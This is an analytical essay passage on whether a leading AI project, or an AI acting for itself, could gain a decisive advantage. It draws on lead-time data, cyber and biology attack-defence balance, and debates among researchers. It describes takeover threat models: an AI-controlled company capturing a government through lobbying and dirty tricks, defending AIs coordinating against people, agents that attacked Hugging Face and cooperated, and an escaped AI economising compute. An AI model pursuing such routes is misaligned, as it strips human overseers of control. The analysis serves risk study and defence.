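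Critics objected that one project would have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined to get so far ahead. Kokotajlo answered that rivals also keep secrets from each other. Suppose ten projects have published 500 discoveries between them, the leader has kept another 60 to itself, and each of the others has kept 50. The nine followers have 450 secret discoveries in total, but each can use only its own 50 and the 500 published ones, which makes 550. The leader can use 560. If projects work faster when they can use more discoveries, the leader's margin will grow.

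Leaks and sales would reduce the leader's margin. Kokotajlo thought neither would speed up as much as research, because spies would still have to work their way into human institutions and investors would still tolerate years of losses. He noted that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

Christiano replied that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on further research, so a company that hoards its technology will fall behind. Kokotajlo realized this would matter more in a fast-growing economy, since investors who could afford a secret project one year might be too poor, relative to everyone else, to keep up the next. He suggested that a government could instead fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war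 easily, but remained doubtful about companies.

Kokotajlo later decided he had made a bigger mistake by confusing a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If rivals make 10 discoveries a year, a project that is 10 discoveries ahead has a one-year lead. Once they make 100 a year, the same 10 discoveries give it a lead of only about five weeks.

A project that relied entirely on its own discoveries would stay the same length of time ahead of an otherwise identical rival. But if nine-tenths of its progress comes from published work, its lead shrinks as everyone speeds up. Holding a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start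 of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He also explained that he imagined a company already controlled by its own AIs taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting it. An AI on this route would need to beat its political opponents, and it would gain the state's resources by winning.

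One of his readers described another way a small lead could matter. Many companies might be able to build a program that planned a nuclear war better than any existing one, but only the United States, Russia or China has an arsenal large enough to benefit from it. The first of these countries to get the program might briefly have a decisive advantage, even though the program would be far from superintelligent.

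### An advantage over whom?

An AI system that could dominate today's world may be unable to dominate the world in which it appears, because its rivals may have advanced too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about competition between countries, using numbered levels of AI capability. If today's best AI is at level 1, a country with level 30 AI might easily defeat opponents at level 1, and perhaps at level 15, but still have no decisive advantage over a country at level 29.

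Countries behind in the race can reduce the leader's advantage. AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing a model's weights, and a rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs. A government that feared imminent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Such attacks threaten large systems most, because an AI that needs 100,000 processors occupies buildings that foreign governments can find. An AI running on two rented servers is hard to find but also much less powerful.

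Another of their arguments does not carry over to an AI acting for itself. They reasoned that a very rapid takeoff would make a country more likely to lose control of its AI, and so would not give the country the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but the uncontrolled AI might hold the advantage instead.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the opposing view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI takes over AI research, progress will compound so fast that even a small lead could only grow. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of "mere months could be decisive" because it might be the difference between human-level and substantially superhuman systems.

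Both views can be right, depending on how fast AI improves. Suppose two projects improve along the same path, with one seven weeks ahead of the other:

| Time for both projects to double their ability | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| A year | 1.1 times |
| A month | 3 times |
| A week | 128 times |

A lead that hardly matters at today's pace of progress could therefore become a huge gap in capability during an intelligence explosion, even if the follower stayed the same number of weeks behind. The follower's best hope would be for the leader to run out of improvements to find, because the follower could then catch up within seven weeks.

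A leader would also need time to turn its ability into military force. Even a 128-fold advantage in software would not let it build a drone factory in seven weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who thought AI advances were unlikely to bring military dominance quickly because strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones.

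### How long leads last now

Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and every later model led for fewer than 100 days.

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, as well as the gap between Chinese and American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills.

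| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each leading model and the one that overtook it | February 2024 to June 2026 | About seven weeks (median) |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Four months on average |
| Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks only | Mid-2026 | Four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 |

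The seven-week figure is for individual models, so it understates how long one company can lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. However, some changes of leader were within the index's margin of error.

The index also covers only models with enough public test results. Epoch AI cautioned that the leading companies do not always release their strongest models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Its four-month estimate rises to six months if an open model has to score higher than an older closed one, rather than close enough that the difference might be chance. The real gaps could therefore be larger. Kokotajlo had predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in a takeoff. If they did, a public index would be least reliable when a lead mattered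 most.

Kokotajlo's range for the necessary lead starts at about four months. A single model's typical lead is less than half that, and the gap between open and closed models is about four months. The average gap between Chinese and American models is well inside his range. But he assumed progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and slower progress would require a longer lead.

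The average distance between open and closed models was 8 points on the index. If each point is worth 16% to 35% more copies, as estimated earlier, about three to eleven copies of the best open model could do the research of one copy of the best closed model. Defenders who could run that many copies for each copy of the closed model might keep up in research, unless the estimate understates how much the difference in quality matters.

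In hacking, the gap between open-weight and closed models may have widened again since AISI measured it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would also match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers later found that Moonshot AI's newest model was the best open-weight model they had tested on offensive tasks, but still far behind the American leaders.

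### Whether other AIs would defend people

A rival model of equal ability can hinder an attacker only if someone has assigned it to guard a network or check another AI's work and given it enough authority to act in time. OpenAI had models as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but took eight days to notice anything suspicious.

Using AIs for defence creates the risk that they will coordinate against people. Carlsmith noted that the only protection against a superintelligent hacker might be a superintelligent security system. If people need AIs B, C and D to restrain A, all four together might be able to take over even though none could alone. People could reduce this danger by using programs that do not pursue goals and tools whose workings they can verify, and by denying the AIs private ways to communicate.

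Keeping AIs apart may be difficult, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face found ways to work together. But those agents came from the same developer and were working on similar tests. An AI would have less reason to trust a competitor's system, which could report it.

The variety of the defenders therefore matters as well as their number. Suppose an attacker needs the help of ten other AIs, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the attacker has about a 35% chance of getting help from all ten. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the attacker's chance is 90%.

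A country that catches up by stealing the leader's model loses some of this protection, because it also gets any hidden aims the model has. A short gap between the two countries would then do little to prevent a takeover by the AI they both use.

Carlsmith suggested several reasons why AIs that had never communicated might also join an attack once it had started. If people caught the first AI, they might tighten control over the others, which would then lose their chance by waiting. Other AIs might want a share of the gains. A war or natural disaster could also improve many AIs' chances of success at the same time. An AI that was content with its position, or expected the attack to fail, would have more to gain by helping to stop it.

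### Attack and defence in computing

Even if all the rival AIs were loyal, equal ability would protect people only where AI helps defence as much as attack. Defenders have some clear advantages in computer security. They can examine their own source code, test their systems as often as they like without fear of discovery, and send a single fix to every machine that runs the program.

Defenders are already using AI in this way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that people disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. Partners with early access to a new model were fixing bugs before its public release. AISI described the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

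A disclosed flaw remains dangerous until the people running the affected machines install the fix. Attackers learn from the disclosure where to look, and hospitals and factories often cannot stop their equipment to update it. If a million machines have a flaw and their owners repair 99% of them, 10,000 are still open to attack.

AISI's tests provide little evidence about whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because rising scores on networks without active defenders measure only attack ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the future balance between attack and defense unknown.

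Starting resources could decide the outcome in particular cases. Many copies of an AI can easily divide the work of searching software for flaws, so the side with more computing power can search more thoroughly. An AI running on a few servers would be at a great disadvantage against the combined defences of the large technology companies, but an AI that controlled one of those companies' data centres would not.

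Cheap open models help both attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for older Claude models. A small firm could afford to test its defences at those prices. An escaped AI could also use such models for simple work and save its own computing power for harder tasks.

### Attack and defence in biology

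Better AI can only partly solve the physical problem that defenders face in biology. AISI found that models score up to 60% above its PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions. The same knowledge could help design a vaccine or a weapon. But a disease can spread by itself, while people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to everyone who needs it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, testing and producing a vaccine took far longer than designing one. Moderna settled on a design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first Western authorisation of a fully tested vaccine came in December, and most of the world waited longer. A defending AI as good as the attacker's might have shortened design from days to hours and saved almost no time overall. It could have helped more by speeding up trials and manufacturing,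 but it would have needed people's permission and equipment.

Some defences work before anyone has identified the disease. Stockpiled masks and better air filters would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, and laboratories that screen DNA orders could stop an attacker from getting the materials. These measures depend much more on advance spending and preparation than on having an AI as clever as the attacker's.

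Shortages of equipment and skilled workers also limit the attacker before a disease is released, as beginners' poor results in the laboratory trial suggest. Defenders face their own shortages afterwards. Loyal AIs would therefore help most by watching suppliers and laboratories for signs of an attack. Once a well-designed disease was spreading, loyal AIs only seven weeks behind the attacker could do little for people who caught it in the first month.
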